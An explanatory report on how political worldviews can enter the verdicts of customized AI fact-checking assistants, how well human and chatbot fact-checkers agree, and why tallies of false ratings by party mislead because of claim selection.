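# Auditing customized fact-checking assistants for a worldview built into their verdicts

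## What a customized fact-checking assistant is and how a worldview can enter its verdicts

A customized fact-checking assistant is a general language model that someone has adapted and offers as a tool for judging whether claims are true. The adaptation can be instructions, limits on its sources or further training. The general model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, is called the underlying model. A user pastes in a sentence from a speech or a social media post and gets back a verdict, a label such as true, mostly false or unverifiable, usually with a few paragraphs of explanation and some links.

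Customized fact-checking assistants range from Grok, the chatbot that X users ask to check posts, to assistants that a single teacher maintains in their spare time. A political party's press office could also make one, and it would look much like the teacher's to users. To tell whether the verdicts rest on evidence or on a partisan premise, an outsider has to know where such a premise could enter, which depends on how the assistant gets from a claim to a label.

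### From claim to verdict

Researchers built automated fact-checkers well before chatbots became common, often as chains of separate programs. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides that work into four tasks: detecting claims, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification. An assistant built on a language model performs much the same tasks, but one model does nearly all of them and may search again partway through. Dividing the process into slightly smaller steps helps when auditing it.

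A fact-check starts with a claim. In Mike Caulfield's assistant, the user picks the claim. *Deep Background GPT Released* shows him demonstrating it on one from the news outlet Education Week, that playing chess can boost performance in other academic subjects. Other systems pick claims out of a stream of speeches or posts, and some look for a match among earlier fact-checks so that they can reuse the old verdict. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) calls this claim matching.

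The model then has to interpret the words. "Boost" might mean that chess causes better marks or only that chess players tend to get them. "Other subjects" might mean mathematics or every school subject. The model usually picks a meaning without showing that it has done so, and it can do this before it has any evidence.

Next, the assistant fetches evidence by writing search queries and reading some of the pages a search engine returns. Standard search engines rank pages by relevance, but *Show Me the Work* (2025) points out that a relevant page isn't necessarily useful for deciding whether a claim is true. The classic design also assumes that the fetched documents are factual, as *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) spells out. Whoever chooses which documents count as evidence therefore decides much of the verdict.

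The model then judges whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to tell. Evidence is rarely clear-cut, so the model also has to decide how to weigh conflicting sources and how much support is enough. Then it picks a label. A claim that is mostly right but overstated might be labeled "mostly true" on one scale and "misleading" on another, depending on the cutpoint, which is the degree of falsity at which a scale moves from one label to the next.

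Finally, the assistant explains the label. This explanation is also generated text, so it may omit premises that affected the label, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached the label.

The chess claim shows how much a verdict can depend on how the assistant interprets a claim. Caulfield told Stefanie Panke, in *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*, that he had thought the claim was garbage. His assistant reported that the research does not favor it but, under the heading "Potential leads", noted promising effects on pupils' self-worth and belief in their own abilities. A tool that interpreted the claim as "chess is good for pupils" could have given it a more favorable label based on the same studies.

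### Three ways to customize the model

The cheapest way to customize a fact-checking assistant is with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model and the user usually does not see. In a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT configured for one purpose, these instructions apply to every conversation and govern how the assistant behaves, while any files the operator uploads serve as reference material, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. The operator can write the prompt in ordinary language, without programming. An operator who reaches the model through a developer's account pays for the prompt by length. In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's prices for the GPT-5.6 models as $1 to $5 per million tokens of input, where a token is about three quarters of a word. At those rates, a prompt of 1,100 words adds less than a cent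 to each check.

OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* explains that when an operator shares a GPT by public link or through OpenAI's store, users can chat with it but cannot view its settings. They see a name, a description and some sample questions. They cannot read the operator's instructions unless the operator publishes them.

A source filter is a rule that limits or ranks the websites from which the assistant may draw evidence. A hard filter is a setting in the search tool. OpenAI lets developers list up to 100 permitted domains and applies no filter if they leave the field out. Perplexity, whose technology runs Truth Search AI on the platform Truth Social, has a search tool that accepts up to 20 domains, as either a permitted list or a blocked list but not both, according to the documentation of the software project TanStack. A soft filter is a sentence in the system prompt that tells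 the model which kinds of source to prefer. Either kind takes a few minutes to set up. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, sends the developer a record of each search query and, optionally, of the domains searched. The developer decides whether to show any of this to the user. The user sees the links that the assistant cites but not the pages that the filter kept out.

The third way is to fine-tune the model, which means changing its internal weights, the numbers that determine its output, by training it further on chosen examples, such as a few thousand claims paired with the verdicts the operator wants. This takes the most labor, since somebody has to collect the examples, run the training, and repeat it when the underlying model is retired. It is also the hardest to inspect. The operator can reread the training examples, but an outsider who downloads the finished weights won't find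 a written statement of any preference in them.

OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning program to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs on or after January 6, 2027. The software company Tessl notes that fine-tuning is still available for open models, and as a paid service for Google's Gemini and, through Amazon, for Claude.

### Deep Background, a published example

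Caulfield customized his assistant, Deep Background, with a system prompt, and it has no partisan purpose. He co-wrote *Verified*, a guide to checking things online, and had taught search for over a decade before he turned his method into instructions for a model. He first wrote them for Claude, under the name SIFT Toolbox. ChatGPT's editor can't save instructions longer than 8,000 characters, a limit operators complain about in the forum thread *How can I increase the ceiling for GPT Instructions beyond 8000 characters*. To make a custom GPT, he therefore cut the instructions from about 3,300 words to 1,100, removing all those for analyzing images. The resulting assistant checks text and is free to anyone with a ChatGPT login.

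Caulfield printed an early text of the long version in full in *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released*, so outsiders can read its instructions, which is unusual. The model should rate evidence from 1 to 5. Original documents and official records get a 5, expert analysis a 3 or 4, and uncorroborated social media posts a 1 or 2. State-controlled media get an asterisk and a warning that they are unreliable where the state's interests are at stake. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model should default to the best-supported position. It should avoid political positions on controversial topics, with the proviso "don't shy away from the truth".

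Nothing in this prompt favors a party. News outlets may score anywhere from 2 to 5, according to their reputation, methods and sources, but the prompt does not say which newspaper has which reputation. The underlying model supplies that. Another author could specify the reputations by adding a dozen words to the prompt, and the tool would look the same from outside.

A customized assistant's accuracy also depends on the underlying model. Caulfield built the GPT for OpenAI's o3 and warned that its error rate would go from very low to substantial on any other model. He called its output on GPT-4o "an absolute mess". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give August 26, 2026 as the date of o3's removal from ChatGPT, and according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, custom GPTs switch automatically to a similar current model when theirs is removed. The same instructions can therefore now run on a model Caulfield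 did not write them for, and they may work better or worse there. OpenAI is also phasing out custom GPTs. Personal accounts can no longer create them, and OpenAI plans to move their makers to plugins, which also bundle instructions with files and connected apps. An audit of any such assistant therefore applies to a particular model on a particular date.

### What counts as an embedded worldview

An embedded worldview is a premise in the tool that moves verdicts in one political direction while the claim's truth and the available evidence stay the same. "Available" evidence means what a diligent searcher could find, not just what the tool retrieved, so a filter that hides half the record can count. The definition does not require intent. The premise may come from the operator or, without the operator's knowledge, from the underlying model.

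A little arithmetic makes this more exact. Score each label for severity, from 0 for "true" to 4 for "false". Take two claims that are equally far from the truth and equally well documented, one welcome to the right and one welcome to the left, and subtract the second claim's score from the first's:

d = severity(right-welcome claim) − severity(left-welcome claim)

On any one pair, d may be 1 or −1 by chance, but over many pairs these chance results should cancel out. If the average stays clearly above zero, the tool leans left, and if it stays clearly below zero, the tool leans right. A tool that leans left on climate and right on crime could still average zero. The hard part is finding claims that are equally far from the truth.

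Plain errors differ from a built-in worldview because they need not favor any side. Several chatbots made errors of this kind when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked them about AI-generated images. The usual quality tests check for such errors. Caulfield, for example, clicked through every link in long answers and found that on Google's Gemini 2.5 his prompt began to produce invented links around the tenth or eleventh. But a slanted assistant would pass this test if all its links led to real pages.

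A lopsided tally doesn't by itself prove that a checker is slanted. Suppose that 40 of 100 statements by one party's politicians are false, and 20 of 100 by the other's. A perfect checker would rate 40 and 20 of them false. A checker that rated 30 of each party's statements false would look balanced but would be slanted toward the first party.

When an assistant states its worldview openly, as in "judged from a libertarian standpoint, this tax is theft", the reader can allow for it. The trouble starts when the assistant relies on the same premise but only labels the claim "true", so the reader doesn't see the premise. Some cases fall in between, such as a tool that declares its outlook on an "about" page but issues bare labels that people copy elsewhere without the declaration.

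### Where the premise can sit

A worldview can enter a verdict most obviously through the sources the assistant treats as reliable. A left-leaning tool might count research by trade unions as scholarship and research by employers' associations as lobbying, and so rate the claim "the higher minimum wage cost jobs" false. A right-leaning tool might treat university departments as partisan and free-market think tanks as neutral experts, and so rate the same claim true.

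The definition of a contested word can also contain a hidden premise. If "racist" covers any law with unequal effects on racial groups, then "the voter ID law is racist" is true if the law lowers turnout more in one group than in others. If "amnesty" covers any route to legal status, then "the senator voted for amnesty" is true even if the bill required fines and a ten-year wait. The first definition suits the left and the second suits the right, and in both cases the assistant can document every fact it cites.

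A worldview can also enter through the burden of proof, which matters most when there is little evidence. A left-leaning assistant treats "the company fired them for organizing a union" as true until the company disproves it, but requires court findings before accepting that noncitizens voted in a county election. A right-leaning one treats the voting claim as true until officials rule it out, but requires a judgment against the company before accepting the firing claim. Telling the assistant to default to the better-supported side doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide what it should do when neither side has much support.

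Slant is harder to spot in "missing context" verdicts, because the added context is often correct. A left-leaning tool marks "border crossings hit a record" as misleading because the count includes repeat attempts by the same people, while a right-leaning tool marks "gun deaths hit a record" as misleading because the count includes suicides. Either note might belong in a good fact-check, but a tool is slanted if it adds such notes only when the number alone helps the other side.

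Finally, a worldview can affect how severely the assistant judges an error. Suppose a Republican says a spending bill will cost $900 billion when the official estimate is $800 billion. A left-leaning assistant rates the claim false, but rates a Democrat's claim mostly true when it overstates the cost of a tax cut by the same percentage. A right-leaning assistant might call a wrong date in a Democrat's anecdote a fabrication and the same mistake by a Republican a slip of memory.

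A reader who sees only the first of these verdicts, "false" on the $900 billion, cannot tell what produced it. A tool that is strict with everybody would give that verdict, and so would one that is strict only with Republicans or one that misread the budget table. A neutral tool might also give it by chance, because language models can answer the same question differently on different runs. To distinguish these cases, the reader would need the verdict a Democrat would have received for an error of the same size, which the tool does not show.

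Reading the explanation closely is of limited help in detecting the premise. In the border and gun examples, every sentence of the explanation could be accurate and every link genuine, because the premise entered through the choice of what to mention. Readers who share the premise will probably not notice it, while those who reject it may see it everywhere, even in verdicts they merely dislike.

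## How far fact-checkers agree, and what yardstick that gives an auditor

An auditor who suspects a slant will usually start by comparing the tool's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers, which serve as the reference verdicts. If the tool rates a claim "false" and the fact-checking site PolitiFact rates it "half true", the difference counts against the tool. That is fair only if another competent person would also have rated the claim "half true". For more than ten years, researchers have tested whether fact-checkers agree, and their results range from near-perfect agreement to rather little. Much of this variation arises because the studies differ in what they count as the same claim and the same verdict.

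### Percentages and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of claims on which two checkers give the same label. It overstates agreement when checkers use one label most of the time, as fact-checkers do because they mostly pick claims that look doubtful. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's ended in "true" or "mostly true".

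Suppose two checkers each rate the same 100 claims, and each calls 85 of them false and 15 true. They agree on 80, which sounds good. But if they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "false" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the claims and "true" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. Luck alone would have given them 74.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa takes the gain over luck and divides it by the largest gain possible:

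κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each checker had called 50 claims false and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.6. The low kappa in the lopsided case reflects real disagreement about which claims are true. Both checkers call 75 claims false but only 5 true, so when one says "true", the other says "false" two times out of three.

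This plain form of kappa treats "true" against "mostly true" as just as much of a disagreement as "true" against "false". It also measures only agreement, so two checkers could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

### Why the studies of human checkers conflict

The highest figures come from the communications scholar Michelle Amazeen, who compared how PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Washington Post's Fact Checker column judged television ads from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* lists agreement of 95 to 100% for every combination of the three, over 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012. That is about three conflicts in 150 claims.

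Poynter (2017), the journalism institute that now runs PolitiFact, pointed out that Amazeen treated all grades of inaccuracy as the same. She told Poynter that she had little choice, because one Pinocchio on the Post's scale of one to four does not consistently correspond to PolitiFact's "mostly true". Merging the grades solves that problem but raises the agreement expected by chance. If each outlet found 95 of every 100 ad claims inaccurate to some degree, chance agreement would already be 90.5%. Agreement was looser on graded scales. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites a correlation of 0.66 between FactCheck.org and PolitiFact from Amazeen's work on 2008.

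Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015) studied the same three outlets on disputed topics instead of ads. As Lee and colleagues summarize the results, the outlets agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism, so the outlets diverged on that topic mainly in what they chose to check. But careful people can read the same budget tables and disagree about whether the debt is dangerous, because the answer depends on forecasts and on how much weight they give to harm decades away.

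Fact-checkers rate uncheckable claims fairly often. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, drew a random sample of 858 PolitiFact checks and judged that 92 (11%) dealt with something uncheckable, such as a vague claim or a prediction. More often, in 279 checks (about a third), PolitiFact gave one rating to a statement that contained several claims. If a politician says that an opponent is an ex-convict and an immigrant, and only one of these is true, one checker may rate the statement half true and another mostly false, even if they agree on the facts.

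In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, the political scientist Chloe Lim (2018) kept the graded labels when comparing PolitiFact with the Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Matching claims appendix for “‘Fact checking’ fact checkers”*, the sample held 1,178 checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post, and two raters found 77 statements that both outlets had checked. That is nearly a quarter of the Post's checks. Lim describes the overlap as one statement in ten, which seems to count both outlets' articles (154 of 1,503). The two outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the "half true" to "mostly false" range.

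In an earlier working paper, Lim measured agreement between fact-checkers at a kappa of 0.52, which the abstract describes as much lower than social scientists accept when they code data. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted that abstract in *Checking how fact-checkers check?*. Allen and colleagues cite agreement as low as 0.47 from Lim's published article.

The working paper also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received completely opposite ratings. Poynter went through the tables and found no statement that one outlet rated fully true and the other rated fully false or one step short of it. Lim had divided both five-step scales in two, so "mostly false" at PolitiFact and two Pinocchios at the Post counted as opposite ratings, though they may well mean the same thing. Poynter has an interest in the matter, but its count follows directly from Lim's tables. *Cross-checking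 journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) later found a similar pattern in statements by President Trump, with fact-checkers agreeing almost completely on whether a statement was false but only moderately on how deceptive it was.

All these samples were small, and people had assembled them by hand. Lee and colleagues used software to compare 11,639 articles from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. The software matched 749 Snopes claims with PolitiFact claims that shared enough distinctive words, and the ratings were identical in 521 of these pairs (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 pairs and sorted them by why the ratings differed.

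| Why the ratings differed | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has labels that PolitiFact lacks | 98 | "Miscaptioned", "Scam", "Satire" |
| The checkers focused on different things | 59 | Did Congress give itself a 21% pay raise in 2022? Snopes: False. PolitiFact: Mostly False, because lawmakers' office budgets had grown |
| The two claims were not the same | 57 | Snopes: five people died in the Capitol riot (True). PolitiFact: only one person died that day (False) |
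| One outlet checked earlier | 13 | Did the rapper DMX have a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack? Snopes: Unproven. PolitiFact, three days later: False |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 | Ben Carson on voter fraud |

The one contradiction came from different readings of the word "anyone". In a 2014 column, Carson, a Republican, wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Years later, a claim circulated that he wanted this for illegal immigrants who voted. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact argued that the word could include any American and rated the claim mostly false. Both had the same column, so better evidence would not have settled the disagreement.

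The one contradiction found in 749 pairs is a lower bound, because the researchers read only the pairs whose ratings differed. When they tried the software on Lim's hand-sorted data, about a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong. The count of agreements could therefore include, for example, two different rumors about the same vaccine that were both rated false. Leaving out the 57 mismatched pairs the researchers did catch raises the share of identical ratings to 75% (521 of 692).

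The 59 differences of focus matter most to an auditor. Lee and colleagues do not count them as conflicts, and on the facts they are right, since both outlets agreed that congressional salaries had not risen. But PolitiFact gave the claim some credit for the office budgets and Snopes gave none. A checker with a political premise could use this discretion to find something to credit whenever a claim suits one side, though nothing suggests that either outlet did so here.

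Allen and colleagues removed most of these complications. They hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers, who each worked alone to research the same 207 news articles and rate the central claims on the same scales. Differences in selection, timing and label names therefore could not affect their agreement. All three gave the same label (true, misleading, false or not sure) to only 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three gave different labels to 8.7%. On average, two fact-checkers gave the same label about 63% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's but for more than two raters, was 0.38.

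The checkers also scored each article on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and reliability. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, with 0.69 for nonpolitical articles and 0.56 for political ones. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the differences, because the researchers had the checkers discuss their larger disagreements in a trial round of 20 articles and found that these were reasoned. A separate group of four journalists rated the same articles and reached an average correlation of 0.67. The articles were hard to judge, though, because Facebook's software had selected them partly as likely to be false or misleading. The checkers would probably have agreed more often on a random sample of everyday claims.

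### Grok and Perplexity against human checkers

Agreement of about 63% between professional fact-checkers changes what counts as a good score for a model. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, describes a test in which 15 language models had to predict which of six labels PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. A second newsroom would not have scored 100% on that test either, and without knowing what it would have scored, an auditor can't tell how much of a model's shortfall is error.

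Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, measured agreement for both human fact-checkers and chatbots. They collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. (The news site Indicator, reporting on the working paper, put the estimate at almost 1.4 million.) These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

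The researchers also had ratings from human fact-checkers for a sample of 100 posts. Grok's verdict matched a human's 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. The humans matched one another 64.0% of the time, close to the 63% among the freelancers Allen and colleagues hired. A tool as good as a human checker should therefore score about 64% on this sample. Both bots fell significantly short of that, by 6 to 10 percentage points, but measuring them against 100% would have put the gap at more than 40 points.

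Grok did better when the researchers reached it through the API, the connection developers use to build their own products. Its agreement with the fact-checkers was then not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. A public bot and the model sold to developers under the same name can evidently perform differently, perhaps because of differences in instructions, search tools or version, so an auditor has to test the product that people use.

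The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. In 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other called it false, and the remaining third fell somewhere in between. Human checkers seem to contradict each other outright less often, but the comparison is loose, since X users pick posts that are badly worded or about events still unfolding, while newsrooms can wait or decline to check a claim. Another yardstick is X's Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and that appear only if people who usually disagree find them helpful. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that the bots also conflicted with these notes, rating as true 21 to 28% of the posts the notes had marked as misleading.

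People who asked Grok for checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Members of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Renault and colleagues note that earlier work found the same difference in ratings by professional fact-checkers and lay crowds. The difference could come from a shared slant or from a real difference in the posts' accuracy.

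The same researchers ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans and found that reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. When participants knew that a check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, but this was not the case for Perplexity. Measuring users' trust in a tool therefore can't replace auditing it, because that trust depends partly on the brand.

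An AI judge that disagrees with the reference verdict may also be right. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems report the news, compared an AI judge's verdicts on factual claims with those of experts. The experts agreed only modestly with one another, with an alpha of 0.39 (like kappa, alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect). Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. The AI judge was correct or had found a real ambiguity in 60% of these cases, so an auditor who scored them all as errors would have been wrong about most of them. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

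### Do checkers who agree share a worldview?

Agreement among fact-checkers is limited as evidence because it could come from a shared premise. The newsrooms that check facts might all hire from the same universities and trust the same experts. An audit that used their verdicts as its yardstick would then pass any tool that shared the premise and flag any tool that didn't. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans, and half of all Americans, said that fact-checkers are biased. The kappas and percentages above can't rule out a shared premise, since it would raise them all.

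A politically balanced panel of raters would help. Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans online and showed each of them only the headline and opening sentence of 20 of the 207 articles. The participants did no research and spent about 36 seconds on each article. The researchers then formed panels with equal numbers of people who preferred the Democrats and people who preferred the Republicans, and averaged each panel's ratings.

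Small panels agreed surprisingly well with the professional fact-checkers. When participants could see which website had published the article, a panel of eight correlated at 0.58 with the average of the three checkers, not significantly below the 0.62 correlation among the checkers themselves. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66. The comparison favors the panels a little, because the average of three checkers is less noisy than any one checker's rating. Even so, if the checkers' ranking were mostly partisan, a panel that was half Republican would be unlikely to reproduce it this closely.

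The panels also did best where the professionals were unanimous. Given one article that most of the three checkers had labeled true and one that most had not, a panel of 26 scored the first higher about nine times in ten when the checkers were unanimous and about three times in four when they disagreed.

Some of the findings do not answer the objection. Democrats' ratings were closer to the fact-checkers' than Republicans' were. This could mean that Democrats judged these articles better or that fact-checkers think like Democrats. Two details count against the second reading, though neither is conclusive. The gap also appeared on nonpolitical articles, and within each party, the ratings of people who knew more about politics, or who did better on a test of careful reasoning, were closer to the fact-checkers'. If the fact-checkers' verdicts followed a Democratic party line, we would expect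 well-informed Republicans to notice and disagree with them more.

A correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation in the checkers' scores unexplained. The checkers could be half a point harsher on claims that suit the right, or the left, and the overall ranking would hardly change. Averaging removes partisan error only if the error is equally strong on both sides, which Allen and colleagues think is likely. If Republicans on a balanced panel err by two points in their party's favor and Democrats by one point in theirs, the average still slants half a point toward Republicans. The participants were also not a representative sample of Americans, and a panel that balances two American parties has no obvious equivalent in a country with six parties.

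The lay panels therefore make it unlikely that fact-checkers' verdicts are thoroughly partisan, but they can't rule out a moderate lean. They also have the practical advantage that a critic can't dismiss them as a newsroom. In a study Glauser describes, both Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning participants preferred experts to laypeople as judges. But they found a lay jury at least as trustworthy as experts if it was large, politically balanced and had discussed the case.

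### Reference verdicts an auditor can defend

The strongest reference verdicts rest on a public record, such as a senator's vote or a court ruling, because the auditor can show the document instead of relying on a fact-checker's reputation. The claim still has to be a single proposition with only one sensible reading, or the Carson problem returns.

For claims that need judgment, the auditor should require at least two professional verdicts that fall clearly on the same side, true or false, and should exclude the middle labels, where Lim found weak agreement. The claims must match in substance as well as topic, so somebody has to read every pair, including those whose verdicts agree. The verdicts must also be independent. In the DMX case, PolitiFact cited the earlier Snopes article, so if the two labels had matched, they would have been weaker evidence than two independent verdicts.

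Such pairs are getting harder to find. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after its writer, Glenn Kessler, left in July 2025. The Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) census counted more than 30 fact-checking projects that stopped posting in 2025 and only 10 new ones. It still lists 437 active projects worldwide, but few check the same American politicians. An auditor may have to hire several checkers to rate the same list, as Allen and colleagues did.

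A lay panel split evenly between Republicans and Democrats can then serve as a second screen. The auditor should report each party's verdicts separately rather than average them. If most Republicans and most Democrats on the panel side with the professionals, a critic from either party will find it hard to call the reference verdict partisan. The auditor should keep claims that fail this screen in a separate group, with the documents attached, rather than discard them. Sometimes one party's supporters are wrong, and a slanted tool would be most useful to them on those claims.

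The auditor also needs to compare the tool's score with the human score. With three checkers, this means measuring how often each pair agrees and how often the tool agrees with each checker, using the same claims and labels. A tool that agrees with the checkers about as often as they agree with one another has shown ordinary accuracy. A lower score means something is wrong with the tool, but not necessarily that it is slanted.

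Disagreement with a single human checker therefore doesn't prove that a tool is slanted. If two professionals agree on 64% of claims, a third would disagree with either of them on about 36 claims in every 100. Someone who wanted to discredit a tool with the same agreement rate could publish its ten most embarrassing disagreements, and could do the same to any honest fact-checker. But a tool that agrees with a human checker as often as another professional would could still be slanted, because all 36 disagreements might favor the same party.

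The direction of the departures is more informative. Suppose half of the 100 claims suit the left and half suit the right, and the human checker gave both halves the same mix of labels. If the tool leaned neither way relative to that checker, about 18 of the 36 departures would favor each side. A split of 27 to 9 or more uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one audit in a hundred. Such a split would show that the tool and the checker lean differently, but the auditor would need the documents, the other checkers and the panel to tell which of them leans.

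The more reliable the reference verdicts, the less they can reveal about a subtle slant. Claims on which two newsrooms and both halves of a panel agree are usually clear, and a tool with a partisan premise can still get them right. Comparing the tool's verdicts with the reference verdicts will catch a crude slant, where the tool gets clear claims wrong and its errors always favor one party. The premise can affect verdicts more in the middle of the scale, on half-truths and disputed wording, where no single verdict is reliable enough to serve as a reference. To find a slant confined to the middle, the auditor has to compare the tool's verdicts with one another.

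## Claim selection: why a count of false verdicts does not show bias

The easiest way to compare a checker's verdicts with one another is to count how often it calls each party's claims false. Critics of human fact-checkers have done this for years, and anyone with a log of an assistant's answers can do it too. A gap between the parties may mean that one says more false things, but it can also appear when both are equally honest and every verdict is correct, because no checker examines everything politicians say.

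### How selection produces a gap

Suppose two parties each make 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. A checker examines some of them and judges every one correctly.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims checked | 100 of 200 (50%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| True claims checked | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All claims checked | 140 | 130 |
| Published false rate | 100/140 = 71% | 50/130 = 38% |

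The checker paid the parties almost equal attention and made no mistakes, yet party A looks nearly twice as dishonest. The gap comes from how strongly the checker preferred false claims to true ones. It was ten times as likely to pick a false claim as a true one from party A, but only two and a half times as likely from party B. In odds, meaning false claims per true claim, the relation is:

published odds = real odds × (share of false claims checked / share of true claims checked)

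For party A this gives 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and for party B 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625. Readers want to know the real odds, but a tally gives them only the product. This can happen even if the checker doesn't dislike party A. For example, party A might make its false claims in televised debates, which checkers watch, while party B makes them in newsletters.

Smart Politics (2011), a blog at the University of Minnesota, published a count of this kind for PolitiFact. Between January 2010 and January 2011, PolitiFact rated 191 statements by current and former Republican officeholders and 179 by Democratic ones. It gave 39% of the Republican statements one of its two worst ratings, "false" or "pants on fire", against 12% of the Democratic ones. Even if all the ratings were correct, the count could have more than one explanation. If the parties were equally honest, PolitiFact's preference for checking false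 claims over true ones must have been about four and a half times as strong for Republicans. If that preference was the same for both parties, the odds that a statement was false, among all the statements each party made, must have been about four and a half times as high for Republicans. The count is consistent with either explanation or a combination of the two.

The same post counted about 85 statements by commentators and groups outside office. There the gap disappeared, with 29% of conservatives' statements and 31% of liberals' rated false or worse. An editor who judged the right more harshly should have produced a gap here too. However, the samples were small, and including the next label, "barely true", brings back a gap of 50% to 41%. Proving biased selection takes far more work than counting ratings, because a critic would need to find similar claims by Democrats that PolitiFact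 had ignored (MinnPost, 2011).

People on both sides have used such counts to support their own views. In 2013, researchers at George Mason University counted 100 PolitiFact ratings and found that 52% of Republican claims were rated mostly false or worse, compared with 24% of Democratic claims. The Washington Examiner's *Once Again, PolitiFact Struggles to Explain Data Showing They Treat GOP Unfairly* treated this as evidence against PolitiFact. Two years later, the New York Times charted politicians by their share of false ratings, and the journalism professor Jay Rosen pointed out how many Republicans were near the dishonest end. Timothy Carney, a columnist at the Examiner, objected that the chart reflected only the claims fact-checkers had chosen to check. His objection was correct, and it also applies to the Examiner's reading of the 2013 count.

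PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, responded to the 2013 count by saying that the site does not try to measure which party tells more falsehoods. But in 2009 he had compared its tables of ratings to the career statistics on a baseball card. Unlike a batting average, which includes every official at-bat, those tables include only the statements PolitiFact chose to rate.

Equal totals don't show that a checker is unbiased either. The checker described earlier rated 30 statements false on each side when the real numbers were 40 and 20, so its totals were equal only because it misjudged claims. A checker can also reach equal totals with only correct verdicts by choosing which claims to check, for instance by selecting a wrong date from one party to match an invented crime statistic from the other.

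### How newsrooms choose claims

PolitiFact's editors use news judgment to choose which claims to check. They ask whether a statement is verifiable and significant, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*. Adair said in 2009 that they check a claim when they think the speaker is wrong, and he later told journalism students, "we are all journalists, we're not social scientists".

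In *PolitiFact is not biased*, Holan (2018), the site's editor, wrote that it uses no formulas to balance its counts. PolitiFact tends to check more statements from a person or party after a series of inaccurate ones. These extra checks would not distort the false rate if the editors picked statements at random, but if they pick doubtful ones, a few bad ratings early on will make a politician likely to get more.

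PolitiFact also says that it checks the party in power more often. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, counted 68 checks of Republicans and 23 of Democrats in the first five months of 2025 and called this partisan targeting. Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress at the time, so we would expect a lopsided count under that rule. The rule can't be the whole explanation, though, since PolitiFact checked slightly more Republicans than Democrats in 2010, when Democrats were in power.

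FactCheck.org comes closer to a sampling rule. Its *Our Process* (2025) says that staff try to spend equal time on claims by Republicans and Democrats by reviewing what both say in the same venues, such as Sunday talk shows and television ads. But they look for statements they suspect are wrong, and drop any that the speaker's evidence shows to be accurate. They therefore publish few checks of true claims, and nearly everyone they write about looks inaccurate. Check Your Fact's *Our Methodology* describes a similar preference for claims that are "extremely misleading or surprising". The Daily Caller, a conservative website, set up Check Your Fact, so this preference isn't confined to newsrooms that conservatives distrust.

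The Washington Post's Fact Checker relied heavily on readers' suggestions to choose claims. For President Trump's first term, it instead tried to catalog every false or misleading claim. The database that Markowitz and colleagues obtained contained 30,573 such claims and no true ones. PolitiFact, using its ordinary rules, rated 938 of Trump's statements in the same four years. Comparing the two totals would reveal differences in the newsrooms' aims and staffing, but not how often Trump was right.

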